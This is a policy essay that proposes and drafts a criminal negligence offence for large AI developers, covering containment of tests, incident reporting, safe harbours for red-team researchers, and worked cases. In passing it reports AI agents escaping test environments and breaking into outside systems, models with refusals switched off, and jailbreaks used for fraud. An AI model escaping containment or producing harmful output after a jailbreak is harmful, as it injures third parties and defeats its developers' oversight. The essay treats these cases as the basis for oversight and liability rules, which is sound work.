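The laws used to convict Sullivan might not cover a company that hid an AI escape. Misprision requires that somebody has committed a felony, and when an agent breaks out of a test by accident, probably nobody has. The obstruction charge depended on an FTC investigation that was already under way. Destroying records to impede a federal inquiry would still be a crime, but a company that quietly contained the escape and kept its records might have broken neither of the laws used against Sullivan. If legislators want to hear about such escapes, they need to create a specific duty to report them.

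Managers can be criminally liable for breaches of a duty that applies only to the company. Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether he was right, because Uber had such a duty and the jury must have found that he wilfully caused Uber to breach it.

Combining a reporting duty with a negligence crime would give managers a stronger reason to hide an accident. The AI companies that disclosed escapes in 2026 admitted to embarrassing accidents but probably not to crimes. Under a "should have known" law, the same disclosure could be the main evidence for a prosecution. A manager who thought nobody else would find out might hide the accident, risking a concealment charge to avoid a likely conviction for negligence.

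The Clean Water Act deals with part of this problem. The person in charge of a ship or facility must report a harmful oil spill immediately, and failing to do so is a crime. Prosecutors can't use the report against that person in a criminal case, except one for perjury or making a false statement. They can still use it against the company, and can prosecute the person using other evidence.

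## How a duty could be drafted so that testing is not deterred

Most of the protection for testers has to come from the definition of the crime, because people whose conduct falls outside it don't have to prove that they qualify for an exemption. Adding an exemption to a vaguely defined crime can't make it safe for testers. Congress tried this in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which restricts breaking digital locks, but few researchers could meet the exemption's conditions.

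Several writers published partial designs for such a duty in 2025 and 2026. Slabe set out the elements of a corporate crime but did not discuss outside researchers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed penalties in civil law for developers who avoid looking for risks. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io, which campaigns for researchers' legal protection, suggested wording for state AI laws.

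### What the developer must have failed to do

The simplest offence would be developing or releasing an "unsafe" AI system, but developers would learn what "unsafe" meant only from prosecutions, much as with "without authorization" in the CFAA. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) makes a similar complaint about state liability bills, which use phrases such as "reasonable protections" without settling who decides what they require. Supporters of the broad offence could reply that a list of precautions written in 2026 may leave out whatever causes an accident in 2028.

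A legislature could instead make it a crime for a company to break its own published safety framework. The company would then know exactly its duties. However, a document written by a private company would define a crime, as terms of service once did, and each company would have a reason to promise as little as possible.

It seems better for the statute to name the precautions and require reasonable care in taking them. A concrete example is the AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that followed OpenAI's disclosure. According to Representative Lieu's office, it would require companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems. A jury can much more easily decide whether a company was able to stop a test than whether the test was "safe".

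Four precautions would cover much of the danger: assessing what a system can do before releasing it, isolating tests and checking the isolation, monitoring tests with a way to stop them, and acting on credible warnings. Isolation and monitoring address failures that have already happened. Slabe recounts that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face break-in and found three intrusions it hadn't noticed. They came from environments that weren't sealed "due to a misunderstanding".

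#### Box-ticking

Critics will say a list encourages paperwork. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", and one organisation told the NTIA that companies might commission audits to escape liability, a practice it called "liability-washing".

According to its summary, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill on advanced AI, would treat a developer as complying with certain requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety rules or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This would give companies certainty, but a developer might agree to the rules and then not follow them.

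Courts could treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of care that prosecutors can rebut. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an accepted professional practice should protect a developer only if it stands up to "logical scrutiny". Suppose an auditor certifies a sealed test environment in March. In June an engineer opens a network connection so the model can download software, and nobody checks the environment again. The certificate shouldn't help the company if the model escapes through that connection.

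Courts could draw on the industry standards that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes as forming around red-teaming, risk analysis and outside audits. *Operational Agency* (2026) already calls red-teaming the industry standard of care. But even with agreement that companies should attack their own models, a jury would still need a standard for how well companies must confine them.

### How careless the developer must be

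Criminalizing ordinary negligence would give everyone in a dangerous industry a strong reason to be careful. But it would also expose people to prosecution for misreading one network setting, because after an accident a prosecutor can nearly always point to one more check that would have prevented it.

A recklessness standard can be hardest on the developers who test most, even though it sounds more lenient than negligence, because the evidence that a developer knew of a danger is mainly in its test reports. Recklessness is the usual minimum for serious crimes, and its supporters can fairly say that prison should be for people who saw a danger and ignored it.

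Gross negligence seems the best fault standard. It covers a company that ignored an obvious danger without ever looking into it, and it excludes ordinary mistakes. The statute has to say "gross" and define it, because judges have read "negligently" in the Clean Water Act to mean ordinary carelessness.

Sentencing could deter testing again if a developer that knew of a danger faces ten years and one that didn't faces two. Judges should treat a deliberate decision not to find out as seriously as knowledge. Ramakrishnan suggests something similar for civil cases: a developer that harms someone would pay extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired independent evaluators.

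Strict liability would avoid arguments about whether a company took enough care. Slabe rejects it for this crime because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability on economic grounds. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage under the safer release and $5 trillion under the other, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under a negligence rule, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care. The example concerns damages, but a fine too large for the company to pay would also remove the financial reason to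 choose the safer release.

#### The burden of proof

Slabe describes his proposal as "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". If the jury thought the company's precautions were equally likely to be reasonable or unreasonable, it would have to convict. Juries could often be that uncertain until there is an agreed way to confine an AI agent.

The rule for officers in *United States v. Park* is a good compromise. An AI company would only have to produce some evidence of its precautions, just as an officer must produce some evidence that he was powerless to prevent a violation. Prosecutors would then have to prove gross negligence beyond a reasonable doubt. Slabe would require more of the company because it holds the evidence, but a grand jury can demand the records of American companies, which have no privilege against self-incrimination.

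In civil cases, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence if a model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. That is reasonable when only money is at stake. In a criminal trial, the same inference would make a model's surprising behaviour evidence of guilt, although developers run tests partly to discover such behaviour.

### How much harm

Slabe's offence requires harm above a threshold, but he doesn't say what the threshold should be. Recent state bills and laws mostly concern catastrophes, though they regulate developers and don't create crimes of this kind. The table uses *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* for New Jersey and California, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* for Illinois, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* for Anthropic's proposal.

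| Text | Minimum harm | Would the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFAA, more serious damage offences | $5,000 in losses within a year, or another listed harm | Almost certainly |
| New Jersey bill A 5275 | 25 deaths | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
| Anthropic's proposed bill | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No |
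| Illinois bill SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |

A very high harm threshold reassures ordinary companies that the law isn't aimed at them, but a crime that requires 50 deaths would do little to prevent another escape like July's. A low threshold covers such escapes, but a victim's investigation costs alone can meet the CFAA's threshold.

A threshold between the two could require death, serious injury, the interruption of an essential service such as a hospital, or $1 million in damage. Investigation costs shouldn't count toward the damage. The $1 million figure is arbitrary, as any figure would be.

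Italy's offence requires only a concrete danger. This is fairer in one respect, because two equally careless companies shouldn't be treated differently just because one was lucky. But red-teamers look for dangers as part of their job, so if creating a danger were enough for liability, a successful test could be evidence of a crime. Requiring harm to somebody outside the company protects contained tests without an exemption.

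#### Proving what caused the harm

Prosecutors must also prove that the missing precaution caused the harm. Suppose a company skipped a test that had an 80% chance of finding the flaw. A jury can't be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the test would have prevented the accident, so the company might escape conviction because it hadn't tested. Courts sometimes relax this requirement in civil cases. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 ruling that a jury may infer causation when an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a particular accident and that accident then happened.

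A criminal statute could require only that the harm be of the kind the precaution is meant to prevent. This concession would help prosecutors, and I would not extend it to ordinary negligence.

A developer may argue that a user who jailbroke its model caused the harm, not the company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would accept this argument only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that developers couldn't rely on weak safeguards. But once a sophisticated jailbreak is public, people without expertise can copy it quickly. How the developer responds after learning of a jailbreak therefore matters more than how sophisticated the jailbreak was.

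#### Whether fines would be enough

Many lawmakers would prefer civil penalties. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that Senate negotiators were discussing whether to require companies to demonstrate reasonable precautions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a model bill that combines strict civil liability with penalties sought by attorneys general.

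Fines can be small relative to a large AI company's revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue. The maximum penalty is $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. That is 4% of AI revenue for the smallest company covered, but 0.2% for one with $10 billion.

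Slabe answers that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction condemns the conduct and lets a court supervise the company's reform. He points out that Congress has already made it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, which was the central failure in TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea.

Supporters of civil penalties seem right about most accidents, since a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Ramakrishnan defends negligence lawsuits but still concludes that no form of liability can replace rules requiring developers to investigate risks in advance. A criminal offense makes sense as an addition to those rules, for gross failures that do serious harm.

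### Who could be guilty

An offence that applies to anyone who develops AI would cover a student who retrains a free model. AI Frontiers notes that large laboratories have compliance teams and smaller ones may not. Most of the danger from new capabilities also comes first from the few companies that build the most powerful models, so an offence limited to large developers would still cover most of it.

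Revenue is a simple measure of size, but a revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a better test in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI safety. The test is based on how much a company spends on developing AI, regardless of how it accounts for the spending.

A size limit would exempt a small firm that turned a powerful downloadable model into a hacking agent and carelessly released it. The firm would still face negligence claims, and anyone who deliberately used the agent to attack people would be guilty under existing law. This gap seems acceptable at first, but it may not remain so as powerful models become cheaper to build.

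#### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, have a stronger complaint because they can't monitor or withdraw those copies. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball distinguishes open-weight release from hosting a model on the company's own machines, and a criminal offence should do so too. An open-weight developer's main duty would be to assess the model before release. After release, it would have to do only what it still could, such as publish a warning.

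Exempting open-weight models altogether would be a mistake. Ramakrishnan points out that after a cyberattack, victims may struggle to show which downloaded model the attacker used, whereas a company that hosts its model has logs. Developers may therefore reduce their legal risk by releasing weights openly, which is more dangerous. A negligence standard partly corrects this, because a jury can consider whether the choice to release them was careless.

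#### Managers and engineers

American companies can be guilty because of one employee's conduct, which would be harsh in a negligence offence. Britain's corporate manslaughter law of 2007 offers a better model. It makes a company guilty only if the way senior managers organised its activities was a substantial element in a gross breach of its duty of care. Under a similar rule for AI testing, one engineer's lapse wouldn't be enough to convict a company, but running a testing programme with no one responsible for checking that the test environment is isolated might be.

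Individual officers should be liable only if they had the power to ensure the precaution was taken and were themselves grossly negligent. This is narrower than the rule in *Park*, and should be, because Park faced a small fine, whereas negligent officers face up to 25 years in prison under the workplace manslaughter laws Slabe helped introduce in Australia.

Engineers who run tests or raise concerns should be entirely exempt from this offence. Otherwise, the person who writes "this connection may be open" in a report would be the easiest person in the company to convict. The exemption would give careless engineers one less reason to take care. An engineer who deliberately sends an agent into someone else's computer would still be guilty of hacking.

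### Why tests inside the company should count

Limiting the duty to released systems, as the Senate's GUARD Act does, would protect in-house testers, but it wouldn't cover the escapes that led to the proposals. Slabe's definition of deployment includes internal use. Ramakrishnan similarly points out that product liability can't cover a model that escapes from its developer's test environment.

If the duty covers internal use, developers will ask for immunity for tests. They can argue that society needs them to run dangerous tests, some with safeguards switched off, and that fear of prosecution will stop them. But the danger to outsiders comes mostly from poor isolation, which a company can improve without making the test less demanding. Immunity for "testing" would also cover the July break-in completely, and companies would soon describe a lot of ordinary internal work as testing.

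Under a containment duty, a company could let a model attack as hard as it can inside a test, provided the company takes reasonable care to keep the attack there. Reducing the model's refusals would never count as negligence by itself, but leaving such a model on a machine connected to the internet without checking the connection could.

Some tests need outside connections, since an agent may have to use a real website or download software. For these tests, the duty should require testers to connect only to systems whose owners have agreed, limit the connection to what the test needs, and monitor it. Breaches of a duty to isolate every test completely would be easier to prosecute, but that duty would ban useful tests.

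### Protection for outside researchers

The new crime would apply only to large developers, so an outside researcher couldn't commit it. She would still face the hacking laws and the company's contract terms. The new law could also make her testing more difficult, because a company worried about prosecution has another reason to block any request that looks like an attack.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* acknowledges that this is an inference, but such filters already obstruct security work. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial AI services blocked its staff's requests, and they had to use an open-weight model on their own machines. Disclose.io therefore wants each bill to state that it does not require developers to restrict or monitor good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test. It also recommends Connecticut's definition of a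 cyberattack, which covers only access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization".

Neither suggestion protects a researcher who tests a chatbot against the company's wishes. She also needs an exemption from the CFAA, which should cover testing for safety flaws, such as responses that encourage self-harm, as well as security flaws. HackerOne has pressed the Justice Department to explain how its charging policy applies to AI, according to CyberScoop.

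#### Sham research

NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026) concedes that lawmakers, police and system operators have trouble telling good-faith research from crime. An exemption based only on intentions would give fraudsters an easy excuse. An exemption based on results would be easier to check. *Running With Scissors* (2026), disclose.io's blog, describes a Latvian draft as protecting "outcomes, not intent". But under that kind of exemption, a careful researcher could lose protection because of what a stranger does with her findings, which she can't control.

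An exemption for testing works better if it limits the researcher's conduct. She would have to take only the data she needs, not demand payment, and take reasonable care to avoid harm, which could mean warning the developer before she publishes or leaving out the most dangerous prompts. A fraudster could meet these conditions while testing a chatbot, but the exemption wouldn't cover any fraud he then committed with its answers.

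The developer shouldn't decide who meets the conditions. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge whether a researcher was acting in good faith. OpenAI widened its promise to cover some AI safety research after seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, so companies can respond to pressure. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

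The exemption also shouldn't depend on a researcher's employer or degree. New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, exempts accredited universities from developers' duties but not independent researchers. *Running With Scissors* reports that the defence under discussion in Britain would cover only about 300 of 69,600 security researchers, or 0.4%.

#### Contract terms

A criminal exemption is of limited use if the company can still sue the tester for breach of contract. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability. A legislature could likewise void terms that forbid good-faith testing or reporting.

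Companies can fairly object to an override of their terms of service, which they also use to remove fraudsters and limit computing costs. The override should therefore stop them from suing a researcher who meets the conditions, but let them cap her queries and, subject to a quick appeal, suspend her account.

### Test results, accident reports and charges

Companies have good reason to worry that their test records could be used against them. *Operational Agency* compares AI logs to internal safety documents, which courts have long admitted in product liability cases, and describes internal risk scores as evidence the other side can demand. Ramakrishnan adds that in civil cases, records showing a developer knew of a risk can expose the developer to punitive damages as well as compensation.

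Legislators could bar prosecutors from using a test result to prove fault if the company acted on it promptly and reasonably, which a judge would decide before the trial. Companies that responded to a warning would then no longer be worse off for having tested. A broader rule that kept every test result out of court would also protect a company that ignored a deadly flaw. Legislators could instead make no special rule, since juries should normally see relevant evidence, but companies would then still have a reason to avoid testing.

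Such a rule must also require companies to keep records, because a company that loses its logs can't show how it responded. According to Roll Call, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended to the Senate that developers preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

Accident reports need stronger protection, since regulators may learn of an escape only from the company. Two lawyers whom Slabe cites concluded that state AI laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the July break-in. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill. A company that reports on time should get a lower penalty, and prosecutors shouldn't be able to use the report itself against the company. A company that reports late should still get some credit, so that a missed deadline doesn't become a reason to stay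 silent, as it can in Belgium.

Staff who report a danger to the authorities need protection from dismissal, and no confidentiality agreement should prevent them from doing so. The NTIA also raised the idea of a safe harbour for companies that share safety information with each other, which would be useful when one jailbreak works on several companies' models.

#### Central approval

The Justice Department already makes prosecutors consult specialists before bringing a CFAA charge. A new statute could go further and require the Attorney General's approval, and a later administration couldn't drop that requirement without Congress. To be useful to outside researchers, the rule should also require specialist advice before agents search a tester's home or seize her computers.

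Central approval makes selective prosecution easier in one respect, because an Attorney General could spare a company friendly with the government and charge its rival. Letting every state prosecute would reduce that risk but expose testers to fifty different judgments. Congress could keep approval central and require the Justice Department to publish its reasons for each decision after a serious accident. Independent technical advice would also help, but it may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that many outside testing organisations employ former staff of the AI companies and depend on those companies for access to their models.

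### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration. It does not come from any bill, and a real statute would need fuller definitions.

1. A large developer commits an offence if it uses, tests or releases a powerful AI system without taking a precaution listed in subsection 2, and
   - the omission is a gross departure from the care that a reasonable developer would take;
   - the way senior managers organised or supervised the work was a substantial cause of the omission; and
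   - the system contributes to serious harm to someone outside the company, of a kind that the precaution is meant to prevent.
2. The precautions are to
   - assess the system's dangerous capabilities before release or regular internal use;
   - isolate a test from computers whose owners have not agreed to take part, and check the isolation before starting;
   - monitor the test and be able to stop it; and
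   - act promptly on credible warnings.
3. An officer commits the offence only if she had the power to ensure the precaution and was herself grossly negligent in failing to do so. No other employee commits it.
4. A person who tests someone else's AI system, or publishes the results, in order to make AI systems or their users safer commits no offence under this Act or 18 U.S.C. § 1030 by doing so. She must take no more data than she needs, demand no payment and take reasonable care to avoid harm. If she offers some evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it. No one may enforce a contract term that forbids this conduct.
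5. Prosecutors may not use an evaluation result to prove fault if the developer acted on it promptly and reasonably. The developer may use it in its defence.
6. Prosecutors may not use an accident report against the person or company that made it, unless it was knowingly false. A court must reduce the penalty if the report came within 72 hours of discovery, and may reduce it for a later report.
7. Only the Attorney General may authorise a charge, after written advice from technical specialists.

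"Serious harm" would mean death, serious injury, interruption of an essential service, or at least $1 million in damage, not counting investigation costs. A "large developer" would be one that spends more than $100 million a year developing AI.

### Four cases

**An outside researcher publishes a jailbreak.** She finds wording that makes a chatbot write convincing fraudulent emails, warns the company, waits 60 days and publishes. A stranger uses the method to cheat pensioners. She isn't a large developer, so subsection 1 doesn't apply to her, and subsection 4 protects her from a CFAA charge and a contract claim. If she had published every working prompt on the first day, she might lose that protection, but prosecutors would still have to prove an existing crime. The company might be liable, but only if it ignored her warning, its failure to respond was gross, and the fraud caused at least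 $1 million in damage.

If a company finds a danger in a contained test, then reports and fixes it, there is no offence because nobody outside is hurt. The case is harder if the fix fails a year later and the model helps somebody shut down a hospital's computers. Prosecutors can't use the original test result to prove fault if the company's response was reasonable, but a judge could admit it if the company had merely blocked one phrase and declared the problem solved. Some of the deterrent to testing remains, because a company can't be sure in advance how a judge will see its fix.

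**A poorly contained test harms a third party.** A company switches off a model's refusals and tests it on a machine connected to the internet. Nobody is responsible for checking the connection. The model breaks into a hospital's booking system, which is down for two days. The company is probably guilty, and so is the head of testing if she had received complaints about missing checks and ignored them. The engineer who started the test is not guilty. If the company reports the escape the next day, its sentence must be lower, but it can still be convicted on evidence other than its report.

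The result changes if the company had a sound procedure, two people checked the connection, and both misread the same setting. That is an ordinary mistake, and the hospital would have to sue for damages.

**A developer skips testing so as not to know.** Managers cancel an assessment of a model's hacking abilities because a bad result would delay its release. Criminals later use the model to interrupt a city's water supply. If the law required proof of knowledge, the missing assessment would help the company. Under the specimen clause, prosecutors have to prove that the company omitted the assessment, but not exactly what it would have found. The criminals' part in the attack would not excuse the company, because preventing such misuse is one purpose of the assessment.

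If nobody misuses the model, the managers commit no crime under this clause. Only a regulator with the power to demand the assessment could do anything about their decision.
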